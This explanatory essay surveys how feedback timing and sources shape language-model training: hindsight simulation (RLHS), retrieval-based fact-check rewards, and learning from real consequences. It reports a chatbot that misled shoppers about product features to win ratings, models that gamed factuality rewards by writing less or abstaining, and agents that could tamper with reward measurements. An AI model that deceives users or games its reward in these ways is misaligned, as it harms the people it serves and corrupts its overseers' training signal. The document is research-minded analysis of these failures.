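All these aids help a rater judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this is often too early. A rater who judges advice immediately must predict how it will turn out, and a model can influence that prediction by making the advice sound better than it is. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater a simulated outcome before they judge the advice.

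Their main experiment used an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them before buying one or leaving. Liang and colleagues scored how well each customer did:

- A customer who bought nothing got 0.
- A customer whose purchase lacked the required feature got −1.
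- Any other customer got the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $800 when another suitable television cost $600 got 0.75.

During training, a large Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcome and supplied 10,000 comparisons. When the model rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose but the customers' true scores fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot described two of three televisions as having 8K resolution, though none did. Satisfaction and true scores both rose when the model rated conversations after simulating the outcome.

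To see whether this held for people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants and gave half of them one chatbot and half the other. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and were allowed to return it, and everyone rated the service again.

| Result with human customers | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
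|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows the kind of rating that developers usually collect, which barely distinguishes a chatbot that served customers well from one that misled them. The difference between the two kinds of rating also appeared outside shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

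Hindsight helps even when the simulator is imperfect, provided that its predictions don't depend on what the chatbot said. If the simulator isn't given the conversation, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. This removes a reason to mislead but doesn't correct the simulator's errors, so a simulator that wrongly predicts that cheese melts in the fridge would still lead a rater to mark down the right answer.

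In the shop, a table listed what each product could really do, but most advice can't be checked against such a table. Feedback based on real outcomes wouldn't need one, but Liang and colleagues chose simulation because exposing people to the results of bad advice is difficult, both practically and ethically. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, but weaker evidence that a simulator can replace experience in subjects where it has less information.

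### Software that checks the facts

If a program can compare an answer with reliable documents, training may not need a human rater. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) retrieved web pages relevant to each prompt and had a language model compare them with the answer. The reward was 1 if the model found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. The human knowledge in this reward came only from what people had written on those pages and what the checking model had learned.

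Another approach is to reward the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, this way, the model learned to include facts that were true but irrelevant, or too general to be useful. Its score on a test of overall answer quality fell from 54.7 to 42.2, but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a version of the share-based reward that also counts detail and relevance, to discourage overly short answers.

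The all-or-nothing reward also has a weakness, because the model can get more reward by writing less. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims has a 59% chance of having no errors, while one with 20 claims has only a 12% chance. Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of true claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the dropped claims were false.

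Short questions show the same pattern. PopQA asks for simple facts, often obscure ones, and GPQA asks difficult science questions. Chen and colleagues first let the model say "I don't know", then made it answer every question. (Some of the shares below follow from others that they report.)

| Test | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% | 20.2% |
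| PopQA, after training | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 20.6% |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 48.2% |
| GPQA, after training | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 48.8% |

The last column barely changed, so training added or erased few facts. It taught the model when to withhold an answer, though the model also withheld a few right answers as a result.

How often a model abstains from answering depends on how much training rewards it for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without severely lowering accuracy, particularly in larger models. According to *KARL* (2026), methods that explicitly train models to abstain still tend to make them refuse too often and lose accuracy.

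Chen and colleagues' reward scores "I don't know" as highly as a right answer, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing. A model trained on this reward alone could get the highest score by saying it every time. The penalty for moving away from the reference model prevents this. When the researchers made the penalty too weak, the model exploited the reward by giving very short and uninformative answers.

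These checks also can't catch errors about things people haven't written down. If no web page gives the number of steps in a lighthouse, the checker finds no contradiction whether the model writes 417 or 500, and both answers get full reward. Someone who had counted the steps would catch the error. Replacing raters with retrieval therefore removes many of their mistakes, but it also loses their unwritten knowledge.

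### Judging the recipe or the cake

Software could instead measure what happens when somebody acts on an answer. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it makes what they call a prejudgement. A person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty also gives human feedback, but this feedback depends on how the cake turned out.

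The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton claim that having people rate a system's answers without seeing the results usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what the system can achieve. If raters undervalue a strategy that works, training discourages it, and the system never discovers its value. For example, a baker who has never tried beetroot in a chocolate cake might mark down every recipe that includes it. Ratings of the finished cakes could correct this mistake.

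Silver and Sutton make the same point with a historical example. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and raters of the time would have approved. People got beyond such ideas by making predictions and observing the results, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do the same.

Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then generated a hundred million more while a proof-checking system tested its work, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For everyday goals, they suggest measurements such as heart rate for fitness or exam results for learning Spanish. A user would state a goal, a neural network would select which measurements to reward, and the user's satisfaction would help correct that selection.

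Raters' judgement limits what a model can learn from their feedback, but this limit is higher than it may sound. Raters can often recognise a better answer than they could produce, which is presumably why WebGPT could outperform the people who had demonstrated its task. Evidence can also change a rater's mind about an unfamiliar idea. The limit applies most strongly when a good answer looks wrong and raters can't test it.

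Learning from consequences also takes a lot of time and effort. Suppose one recipe produces a tasty cake 80% of the time and another 60% of the time, because ovens and tastes differ. To have a 95% chance of picking the better recipe by counting successes, somebody would have to bake each about 27 times. An experienced baker can see in seconds that a recipe is missing baking powder. AlphaProof avoided this effort because checking a formal proof takes only computing time and the result doesn't depend on luck.

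Safety is a more serious objection. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the essay, accepts that powerful future systems may have more in common with MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, than with language models. But it strongly disputes that researchers know, even in outline, how to make such systems follow human commands or care about people's welfare.

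A system that can act on the world can also interfere with the measurements used to reward it. A fitness assistant rewarded for a low resting heart rate might discourage its user from wearing the monitor on stressful days. Nakano and colleagues gave an early example of this risk, noting that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia and then cite its own edit. Their model, WebGPT, couldn't do this because it could only search and follow links. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user's satisfaction correct the reward, but this brings back the danger that the system will learn to please the user.

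Many questions also have no measurable outcome. No future event will show whether a war would have started if a particular minister had resigned. Other questions have a checkable answer, but a mistake doesn't affect the person who asked. A visitor who hears that the lighthouse has 416 steps will enjoy the view just as much as one who hears 417, so feedback based on their satisfaction can't correct the number. Somebody has to count the steps and tell the model.
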